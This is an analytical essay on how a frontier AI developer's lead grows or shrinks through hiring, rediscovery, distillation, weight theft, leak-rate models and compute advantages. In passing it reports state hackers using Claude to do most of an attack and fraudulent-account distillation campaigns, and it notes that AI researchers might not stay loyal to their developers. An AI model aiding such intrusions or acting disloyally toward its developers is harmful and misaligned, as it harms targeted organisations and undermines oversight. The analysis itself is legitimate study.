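A researcher who joins a competitor brings ideas, practical skill and knowledge of which experiments failed. These can be enough to create a new leader. In 2021, Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which was at the frontier within a few years. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

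Hiring doesn't always have such large effects. In the summer of 2025, Meta used very large pay offers to hire several OpenAI researchers, some of whom had worked on OpenAI's most advanced models. Meta was reportedly still paying for Claude in 2026, so hiring a few well-informed people had not ended its need for a competitor's model.

Some employees take documents as well. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers to benefit businesses in China. Companies can limit the damage by telling each researcher only what they need to know, but this slows the company's own work because researchers can't easily build on one another's results.

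Faster research would make hiring a competitor's employees a less useful way to learn its methods. Recruiting someone and putting them to work takes months, however fast the AI is. If research runs ten times as fast, an employee who spends six months between projects misses the equivalent of five years of progress at today's pace. Once AI does more of the research, companies may also need fewer people who understand the whole system and could take that knowledge elsewhere. A single powerful idea could still leak this way, since one person could explain it in an afternoon.

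### What a released product reveals

When a company releases a new kind of product, competitors learn that it can be built, and they no longer have to spend money finding out which of many approaches might work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through many steps before it answers. OpenAI said it had used practice and reward to train the model to reason, and that the model did better when it had more time to think, but it did not publish the details of its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model in November and published its own method in January 2025.

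Outsiders can sometimes infer technical details from a model's answers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one small component of some OpenAI models this way. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this harder. The rest of a model's weights are much harder to infer.

This kind of leak starts on the day of release, and AI researchers could turn a hint into a working method faster. But the leak stops if the leader keeps its best model inside the company, as some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in 2026.

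### Independent rediscovery

Competitors may also find the same idea without any hint. After DeepSeek published its method, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The discovery was only partly independent, because DeepSeek knew from o1's release that the general approach worked.

A British case more clearly shows the difference between keeping a discovery secret and keeping an exclusive advantage. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way to send secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The government kept his discovery secret for 24 years, until 1997. But its exclusive advantage lasted only four years, because three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same method in 1977, and it became famous as RSA.

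This case supports Hanson even if Yudkowsky is right that some organizations can keep secrets. Once the ideas needed to solve a problem are available, many people tend to work on it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently.

Rivals rediscover an advance sooner if their own research speeds up. If AI made everyone's research ten times as fast, a rediscovery that would have taken four years would take about five months. But in those five months the leader would also do about as much research as it used to do in four years, so the gap in ability would be about as large as before. If only the leader's research became faster, rediscovery would still take four years, and the leader could move much further ahead in the meantime.

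### Distillation

A competitor can also acquire abilities through distillation, without learning how the leader produced them. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but they generally forbid customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of organized distillation campaigns that exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Also in February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy the abilities of OpenAI's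 models, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini model.

Anthropic said it was responding with software that detects suspicious patterns of use, stricter checks on accounts, and changes that make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. It was also sharing information with other AI companies. OpenAI had already chosen to show users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. These measures can make the product worse for honest customers, who want quick access and full explanations, and a company still has to show customers the answers it sells.

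DeepSeek measured the effect of distillation in its 2025 paper on the R1 model. It trained an open model with 32 billion weights, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, in two ways and tested both versions on a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students.

| Model | Score on the contest |
|---|---|
| Open model after practicing on problems by itself | 47.0% |
| Same open model after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 | 72.6% |
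| R1 itself | 79.8% |

Distillation closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the model that practiced alone and the much larger teacher. But DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use all of its reasoning, whereas customers of OpenAI or Anthropic usually cannot see their models' full reasoning. It is also easy to check answers in mathematics and discard the bad ones.

Earlier results were less impressive. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained weaker models on ChatGPT's answers. The models copied its confident style, and human raters at first thought they were nearly as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples did not cover. Distillation seems to work best when the student model is already strong and the training questions cover the abilities its developer wants.

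How much distillation contributes to Chinese models is much less certain. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, judged after Anthropic's announcement that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably too few to matter much, while the other two companies' much larger totals might have helped more. MiniMax's total was about 16 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, and DeepSeek's total was about a fifth of that number. These counts are a rough guide at best, because a small set of well-chosen examples can teach a strong model a lot.

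DeepSeek also has evidence that it could make progress without distilling a foreign model. An experimental version of R1 improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on the same contest through practice alone. Its base model may still have benefited indirectly from American models. DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them deliberately. Anthropic used its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so it had a reason to stress how much its rivals depended on American models. The evidence shows that distillation can save a competent developer a lot of work, but not that Chinese developers would be far behind without it.

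If a leader keeps releasing its models, competitors can distill them however fast it advances, because they can start collecting a new model's answers within a day of its release. But they can query only the models the leader sells, so they can't use distillation to copy any lead it holds in unreleased models.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including those the developer has not offered to customers. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to selected researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

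*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights. It describes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
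| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

RAND expected that protection against the strongest attackers would require much more investment over several years. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for its most capable models, with more than 100 measures. Anthropic aimed to stop criminal groups and other attackers without a state's resources, but did not claim to be able to stop sophisticated state attackers or sophisticated insiders. This falls short of RAND's level 3, which includes insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework of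 February 2025 recommended roughly level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, well above the protection Anthropic claimed for its models.

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At one megabyte per second, copying it would take more than 11 days, which gives defenders time to notice. This limit doesn't protect ideas, because researchers can remember them. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details of its technology from employees' conversations.

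AI may speed up theft more than Kokotajlo assumed in 2019. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses and watch for intruders. Nobody has shown which side gains more, but it is no longer safe to assume that AI will speed up research without also speeding up spying.

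Kokotajlo and four co-authors later made a theft central to *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast they published in April 2025. In it, Chinese spies routinely obtain some algorithmic ideas from OpenBrain, the fictional American company that leads in AI. Stealing the weights is a much larger operation, and China's leaders think it may work only once, because OpenBrain will notice and improve its security. They must therefore choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which has been tripling the speed of OpenBrain's research. A monitoring AI detects the transfer too late to prevent it.

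The scenario is compatible with most of what Kokotajlo wrote in 2019. Leaks can be rare, as he expected, but a single leak can still erase most of a project's lead.

### A stolen model is a snapshot

A common reply to concern about theft is that stolen weights show only where the leader was on the day they were taken. The thief does not get the leader's staff, its chips, its records of failed experiments or the model it will train next. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain soon makes new algorithmic discoveries and builds Agent-3, while China has the stolen Agent-2 and fewer chips.

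The Soviet bomb supports part of this reply. The stolen design saved time for a program that already had excellent scientists, but they still had to produce plutonium and design the next bomb themselves. In 1951 they tested that next bomb, which was lighter and more powerful than the stolen design.

Stealing a model that can do AI research gives the thief a research workforce as well as a product, because the model can help design its own successor. The thief can run as many copies as its chips allow. It can also distill the model without facing account checks or having the model's reasoning hidden from it. The better the model is at research, the more a single theft helps with later advances.

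Suppose a leader is 12 months of ordinary progress ahead and has a model that makes research three times as fast. After three months, the leader finishes a second model that makes research five times as fast. A rival either steals the first model at the start or steals nothing. A rival with half the leader's chips and staff works at half the speed with the same model.

| Rival's resources | Theft at the start? | Gap just afterward (months) | Gap after three months | Gap after six months |
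|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the leader's | No | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Equal to the leader's | Yes | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Half the leader's | No | 12 | 19.5 | 33 |
| Half the leader's | Yes | 0 | 4.5 | 15 |

The snapshot reply is right that the gap opens again. Six months after the theft, a rival with half the resources is further behind than it was before the theft, but without the theft it would have been more than twice as far behind. The calculation assumes, in the rival's favor, that it can use the model immediately and that having the weights is as good as having the knowledge behind them.

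If the rival could steal the second model too, the gap would close again after three months. A leader that discovers the first theft will try to prevent another, and its success will depend largely on how quickly it can improve its security. RAND expected the highest levels of protection to take years to achieve, while the leader in this example replaces its best model in three months.

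## How a lead grows or shrinks when ideas spread

Whether a leader's lead grows or shrinks depends on whether it makes new advances faster than its older ones reach competitors. People on both sides of the dispute have used simple models to work this out, and one of them, Kokotajlo, later found a mistake in his model that reversed much of his argument.

### The usual lag and the length of a takeoff

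In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the usual lag between the leader and the runner-up. He estimated that lag by looking at six technologies that both the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
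| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

These lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Bostrom concluded that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and that several projects probably would go through a slow one together. A moderate takeoff lasts about as long as these lags, so it could involve one project or several.

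Six races are a small sample, and they overlap. For example, the Soviet rocket that launched the first satellite and the first person into space began as a missile. All six technologies needed factories, reactors or launch sites, which a country cannot get just by learning an idea. The lags therefore reflect how fast two rich governments could build things as well as how fast they could learn.

Lags were once much longer. China may have been making silk by 3000 BC and kept the method secret until about AD 300, when a Japanese expedition captured some silkworm eggs and four young women who knew the craft. Bostrom thought globalization and surveillance might shorten modern lags further, but not to zero. If two projects try different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely.

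A commenter on Grace's summary of the chapter doubted this, because a rival that had the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. The objection is stronger for a finished AI model, which a thief can run immediately, than for a research program, where a company that has spent a year on the wrong training method has to redo much of its work.

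Bostrom added that two projects can go through takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart. Suppose takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. Each project needs nine months to reach the point where its AI contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the nine-month point. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the distance between them grows once the one in front passes the top and speeds up on the way down.

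This example assumes that the rival is as good as the leader but started later, and that nothing important leaks. If the rival could copy the leader's AI in month 10, it would skip most of the slow part.

### How seven days could become a gulf

Yudkowsky's version of the argument is more extreme. In his local scenario, the nearest competitor may be only seven days behind, but the leader's abilities grow so fast near the end of takeoff that a seven-day lead is enough to shut its competitors down or restrict their growth. In his global scenario, nobody can solve 90 percent of an important problem before somebody else can solve 88 percent of it.

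How much a week matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a single number measures capability and doubles at a steady rate.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability compared with a rival seven days behind |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.01 times |
| One month | 1.2 times |
| One week | 2 times |
| One day | 128 times |
| 12 hours | About 16,000 times |

A seven-day lead amounts to Christiano's 10,000-fold jump only if capability doubles about every 13 hours. A six-month lead amounts to the same jump if capability doubles every two weeks.

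In Eth and Davidson's case where r = 3, if the first doubling takes 30 days, the tenth takes only about 11 hours. A seven-day lead would by then be enormous, unless physical limits had already slowed progress. In their case where r = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, and a seven-day lead never puts the leader more than about 18 percent ahead. Yudkowsky's gulf would therefore open only if a strong feedback loop lasted for many doublings.

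It also requires the leader's advances to stay private for a week, which is much easier than keeping them private for a year. Most ways ideas leak take longer than a week, except when a rival already has access to the leader's systems and can copy each new model as it appears.

Yudkowsky suggested that one such spike might come when an AI predicts the shapes of proteins well enough to design tiny machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in late 2020, and a group at the University of Washington had a program nearly as accurate by mid-2021. No such machines followed. This milestone looked more like his global scenario, although he was imagining a superintelligence with this ability, and AlphaFold could only predict protein shapes.

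### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo wanted to show that a project could build a decisive lead even if takeoff lasted years. In his 2019 model, each project discovers ideas at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hoard each one. A project can use all public ideas and its own hoarded ones, but not ideas that other projects hoard.

Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas. The leader hoards another 100, the runner-up hoards 80, and three smaller projects hoard 60 each. The four rivals have 260 hoarded ideas between them, far more than the leader, but each can use only its own and the public ones. The leader can therefore work with 1,100 ideas and the runner-up with 1,080. If having more ideas helps a project find new ones, the leader adds to its hoard fastest and pulls further ahead.

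In the model, the leader only has to stay ahead of each rival separately, as long as the rivals don't pool what they know. Kokotajlo used the model to answer people who said that a project could win only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined.

He then accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo thought a country 30 years ahead of all others during the industrial era could have conquered the world. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Technology projects often have leads of that size, so he gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project could get a DSA.

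Within months, Kokotajlo noticed a mistake in his argument, which *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021) explains in detail. He had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 50 ideas a year, it needs two years to get as many as the leader has now. If research speeds up and the rival gains 500 a year, it needs only 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The leader still has the same 100 extra ideas, but its lead in time has shrunk by 90 percent. To stay two years ahead, it would need 1,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

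Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. Suppose each car speeds up by 3 meters per second every second. The first car is 13.5 meters ahead when the second one starts, and 76.5 meters ahead seven seconds later. But the second car reaches every point on the road three seconds after the first.

Most projects also use ideas available to everyone. Kokotajlo represents these as a strong wind pushing both cars. If the leader makes 10 percent of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90 percent from public research, the wind provides 90 percent of its acceleration. The second car gets the same push at the same time, even though it is farther back. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time by which the second car trails shrinks a lot.

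If progress becomes ten times as fast, the lead needed for a DSA falls from 30 years to three. But a project that starts three years ahead also sees its lead shrink, to about 0.3 years, unless it hoards ten times as many ideas. Kokotajlo had argued that acceleration could turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one, assuming that the project could stay three years ahead. He judged that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the 20th century.

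A commenter asked whether getting a DSA depends on a lead in ideas instead of a lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that there was probably a better model along those lines. If so, the 100 hoarded ideas are worth the same at both speeds, and faster progress by itself doesn't change the leader's chances, which improve only if its hoard grows.

Another commenter thought Kokotajlo's claim that a DSA was possible still held. Kokotajlo answered that his argument now supported almost the opposite conclusion, because leads shrink automatically when many projects contribute to the takeoff. But he still thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company to gain a DSA.

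### Where a lead settles

Hoarded ideas in Kokotajlo's model never leak. A short equation shows what happens when they do. Suppose the leader's AI improves by *a* units a month, while the follower's own research improves its AI by *b* units. The follower also picks up a fraction *d* of the remaining capability gap each month, through whatever mixture of hiring, theft, copying and rediscovery is available. If the gap is G, then each month it changes by

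a − b − dG

The follower learns more from the leader when the gap is larger, so a small gap grows and a large one shrinks. The gap stops changing at G = (a − b)/d, where the follower's learning offsets the leader's faster research. From then on, the follower advances as fast as the leader, even though its own research is slower.

The leader moves *a* units a month, so it reached the follower's current position G/a months ago. Once the gap settles, this lead in time is (a − b)/(ad), which cannot be more than 1/d because (a − b)/a cannot be more than 1. For example, if the follower gains a tenth of the gap through leaks every month and does no research, it settles ten months behind, however fast the leader is.

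| Case | a | b | d | Capability gap | Clock-time lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the leader becomes three times as fast | 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 24 | 8 |
| Both become three times as fast | 3 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 12 | 4 |
| Both become three times as fast, and so do leaks | 3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 4 | 1.3 |

When only the leader speeds up, its capability lead becomes six times as large, but its lead in time only doubles. When both speed up, the follower is still four months behind, but three times as much progress now happens in four months. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about this situation, in which the capability gap grows even though the lag stays modest. If leaks speed up as well, the capability gap doesn't grow, and the follower is only about 40 days behind.

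Leaks can even offset an advantage that only the leader has. If the leader and the leaks both become three times as fast while the follower's own research stays the same, the capability gap settles at 8 units, twice its starting size, but the clock-time lead shrinks to 2.7 months.

The equation can also include Kokotajlo's wind. Suppose public research adds 9 units a month to both projects in the starting case, so the leader makes 10 units of progress a month and the follower 9.6 before any leaks. Nine-tenths of the leader's progress then comes from outside, as in his example. The capability gap is still 4 units, but the leader covers it in 0.4 months.

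The table shows the final size of each gap, which takes time to reach. When a tenth of the gap leaks each month, the gap takes about seven months to move halfway to its new level. If only the leader becomes three times as fast, the gap grows from 4 units to 13 in the first six months, on its way to 24. The clock-time lead first falls from 4 months to about 3.1, because the leader now covers the same distance in less time, and then rises toward 8. If the takeoff lasts only six months, the follower is much closer at the end than the table shows.

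A real takeoff would probably keep accelerating. If both projects start with the speeds in the first row, both speeds double every six months, and *d* stays at 0.1, the capability gap eventually doubles every six months too, while the clock-time lead settles at about 2.1 months. If the speeds double every month instead, the clock-time lead settles at about 19 days. In both cases the capability gap grows without limit, even though the rival reaches each level of capability within weeks of the leader.

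Much therefore depends on whether leaks speed up when research does. If they barely speed up, as Kokotajlo expected, *d* stays nearly constant. A commenter on his review used this point to defend Kokotajlo's original conclusion. In the review, Kokotajlo accepts that this is a factor but leaves open whether it outweighs the automatic shrinking of clock-time leads.

The right answer probably differs between the routes, since distillation can keep up with a faster leader more easily than hiring can. A leader can also change *d* by deciding what to release. If it stops selling its best models just as research accelerates, *d* could fall while *a* rises, the combination that helps it most. If it publishes everything promptly, *d* becomes very large and the gap in ideas almost disappears.

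### When the follower can no longer learn from the leader

The equation assumes that a follower learns more when it is further behind. Bostrom doubted that this would always be true. A cyclist riding close behind another is sheltered from the wind, but loses that shelter by falling too far back. Similarly, a follower may be too far behind to understand the latest advances, or those advances may depend on a kind of system that the leader has moved to and the follower doesn't have.

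A cap on how much the follower can learn each month would remove the limit on the lead. If only the leader becomes three times as fast, the follower must learn 2.4 units a month from the leader to keep up, compared with 0.4 at the start. Suppose it can never absorb more than 1 unit a month. It reaches that cap after about three and a half months, when the gap is 10 units, and from then on the gap grows by 1.4 units every month. Two years after the leader speeds up, the follower is about 13 months behind, more than the ten-month maximum that the simple equation allows.

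Whether this happens depends partly on what leaks. A country without trained physicists could have done little with the plans for an atomic bomb, but a stolen AI model can help its new owner understand how it works. A model trained to do research can also explain the leader's papers. The follower's ability to learn might then grow along with the gap. This effect is unusual among technologies, and it favors a global takeoff.

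Bostrom gave other reasons why leaks might decrease as a leader gets stronger. The leader might be able to protect its secrets better or sabotage its rivals' research. If AIs did the work, there would be no unhappy employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. The last point assumes the AIs are loyal to the project, which their developers might not be able to guarantee.

### A leader that slows down

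The equation also gives how long a leader could stop, for example to make its AI safer, before the follower caught up. Stopping sets *a* to 0, so the gap shrinks at a rate of b + dG per month. The follower draws level after ln(1 + dG/b)/d months, where ln is the natural logarithm. In the starting case this takes 5.1 months, although the follower is only four months behind.

The follower needs the extra time because the leaks dwindle. While the leader was moving, the follower got 40 percent of its progress from them. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn as it catches up, and for the last part it has to rely on its own slower research.

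An economist at Texas A&M University has built a much more detailed model around this effect. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work of AI research, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1. Progress accelerates because compute doubles every six months and because better AI makes research more productive, so the second half of the scale takes only about three months. The follower's progress is

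own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ plays the same role as *d*. The follower's own research speeds up as its compute and its AI improve. The second term drops to zero if the follower catches up with or passes the leader.

Gan chose the model's numbers so that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the model, they imply that 10.6 percent of the gap leaks each month and that the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from leaks, but neither percentage was measured. In a simpler version with constant speeds, the share from leaks rises to 94 percent if the follower starts four months behind and falls to 58 percent if it starts eight months behind, with the catch-up time kept at 12 months.

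A follower can also be six months behind for different reasons. Gan kept the lag at six months and varied how much of the follower's progress came from leaks.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from leaks | Its own research capacity compared with the leader's | Months to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 |
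| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 |

If the leader pauses, a follower that depends on leaks is therefore much less of a threat than a self-sufficient follower with the same lag. The clock-time lead alone doesn't show whether the follower has progressed through leaks or its own work.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. If speeds are constant, the follower never overtakes it as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full pace when the two have equally good AI. Because doubling the pace in this model takes four times the compute, the leader could cut research from 50 percent of its compute to about 0.9 percent and stay ahead. If it cut research to 0.5 percent, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months.

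But a leader that stayed barely ahead would have little time to react to a surprise. At the lowest safe speed, the time the follower would need to catch up falls almost to zero by the end. If the leader spends 5 percent of its compute on research, that time never falls below four and a half months.

Gan found that the timing of a slowdown also matters. The model assumes that a single project developing AI at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. When both countries race, the chance is 80 percent. A 12-month pause at the start, in which the leader does safety research, reduces it to 29 percent. But a rule that slows the leader only when the monthly risk gets too high raises it to 97 percent, because the leader slows near the end and the follower catches up with AI that is equally powerful but less safe.

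These results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends when either country reaches the top of the scale. If the follower also has to finish its own takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent when both race and still 94 percent after the 12-month pause.

If both countries pause research, the gap between their AIs stays the same, but it protects the leader less over time because both keep adding compute. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after one year, and 5.7 months after two.

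A follower that catches up can still lose, though. In one of Gan's cases, the follower secretly works through a 36-month pause and passes the leader. It then slows down because it has nobody to learn from. The leader restarts on schedule, overtakes it and reaches the top of the scale first, less than four months later.

In the model, better security could also prolong a lead. Halving the leakage rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, whereas cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Both figures assume the same starting capability gap. They probably understate the benefit of security to a leader that keeps advancing, because less leakage would also let the gap grow over time.

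### What these models leave out

In Gan's model, the leader's full-speed progress becomes about 28 times as fast during takeoff, while the leakage rate stays at 10.6 percent a month. This is close to what Kokotajlo assumed in 2019, and Gan offers no evidence for it. If leaks sped up in proportion, the follower would be much closer to the leader by the end and would catch a paused leader sooner.

Leaks also arrive unevenly, which a constant rate doesn't capture. A single theft can close most of a gap overnight, and then nothing more may leak for a year. Steady and uneven leaks might both average 10 percent a month, but the difference would matter a great deal to a leader that needed only one undisturbed month to finish.

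In these equations, ideas travel only from the leader to a single follower. But a leader can also learn from what its followers publish, and there is usually more than one follower. Bostrom pointed out in his paper on openness that a large enough group of close competitors will probably include at least one willing to continue without adequate safeguards. A leader planning a pause has to think about the rival that would catch up soonest, which may not be the one in second place when the pause begins.

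Gan also fixes the follower's research plans and the growth of compute in advance. A real government might spend far more if its rival pulled ahead, or relax if its rival paused. Gan's model omits the decision to hoard, which is central to Kokotajlo's model, so the leader cannot reduce leakage by keeping its best AI off the market.

Nobody has measured *d* directly. One could estimate it from how long competitors take to match each new model, but only by separating what they copied from what they would have discovered anyway. If those delays have shortened as research has sped up, leaks may be speeding up too, although Kokotajlo's wind would also shorten the delays.

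## Computing power, money and users as advantages that copying does not transfer

A rival that learned everything the leader knew would still need its own chips to use that knowledge. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers cannot stop very well-funded thieves, none of them is likely to get far ahead, because competitors can always catch up by stealing the weights. The paper assumes that the thief is good at using and improving the stolen model. The thief also needs compute to run many copies of it, test ideas and train its successor.

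### The same model on ten times the chips

Suppose two projects have the same weights and the same research notes, but one has 1 million chips and the other has 100,000. Each uses half its chips to run copies of the model as researchers, 30 percent to run experiments and 20 percent to train the next model. A copy needs one chip, an experiment needs 1,000 chips for a week, and training the next model takes as much computing as 600,000 chips do in a month.

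| | Larger project | Smaller project |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| AI researchers at work | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Experiments per week | 300 | 30 |
| Time to train the next model | 3 months | 30 months |

The smaller project could finish its next model in six months by putting every chip into the training run, but until then it would have no chips left to run AI researchers or experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, the larger project's research goes ten times as fast.

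Leaks reduce this disadvantage without removing it. Suppose the smaller project learns every new method immediately, software efficiency doubles every six months, and both projects triple their chips every year. The effective compute of the most powerful model each can train then grows twelvefold a year, and the smaller project reaches each level about 11 months after the larger one. If AI researchers cut the doubling time for software to one month, the delay falls to about three months, but the larger project still runs ten times as many copies.

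### How money becomes compute

A lead in compute can also grow. A better AI attracts customers and investors, and their money buys more compute, which helps make the AI better still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds this loop to a model of AI progress. In the model, the output of a whole economy or the revenue of one company pays for the compute used in experiments, training and running models. That compute raises capability, which in turn raises output or revenue.

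Users provide data as well as money. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that better models attract more use, which gives their developer private feedback for further improvement. But a model's profits depend on how much better it is than the competition, so even the leading model quickly loses value if its developer stops keeping up.

Anthropic's growth illustrates the loop. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Compute costs came to 58 percent of that revenue, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. In all of 2023, the company spent $433 million on compute. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this spending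 has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

A company with more compute than its rivals increases its relative lead only if its compute grows faster than theirs. If one company has ten times another's compute and both amounts double every year, the difference in chips grows but the ratio stays at ten. To increase the ratio, the leader has to earn more from each chip than its rival, or raise more money from investors. A better model helps with both, as long as rivals don't soon offer one nearly as good.

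A follower with a better product can also use the loop to overtake the leader. OpenAI started 2026 with more compute and more revenue than Anthropic. But according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026), Anthropic's revenue had reportedly reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August.

### Where the loop slows down

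Chip supply is one limit on how fast a leading project can add computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the chip industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, starting from about $1 trillion.

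Companies also need time to build data centers. The largest go from empty land to operation in just under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Long (2026), in an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, lists the obstacles: finding sites, connecting to the grid, getting permits, overcoming local opposition and obtaining scarce parts. If a takeoff lasts a year, a data center started during it will be finished too late to affect the outcome.

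Renting computing power is faster than building data centers, but the owner can be a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data center with the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, develops its own models. Long notes that either side can cancel the deal with 90 days' notice. An owner that believed its own AI was about to take off would have a strong reason to take the chips back.

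Customers are the other weak point. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term contracts, but the company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030. Its customers can leave much faster than it can get out of its commitments. Lenders and investors did not seem worried, and Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A leader can also have more customers than it can serve. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and a company that runs out of capacity loses business to its competitors.

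### Who had the compute in 2026

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same processing power. It estimates that about 16 million were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of them.

| Developer | Rough compute at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million |
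| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| Meta's AI lab | About 1 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |

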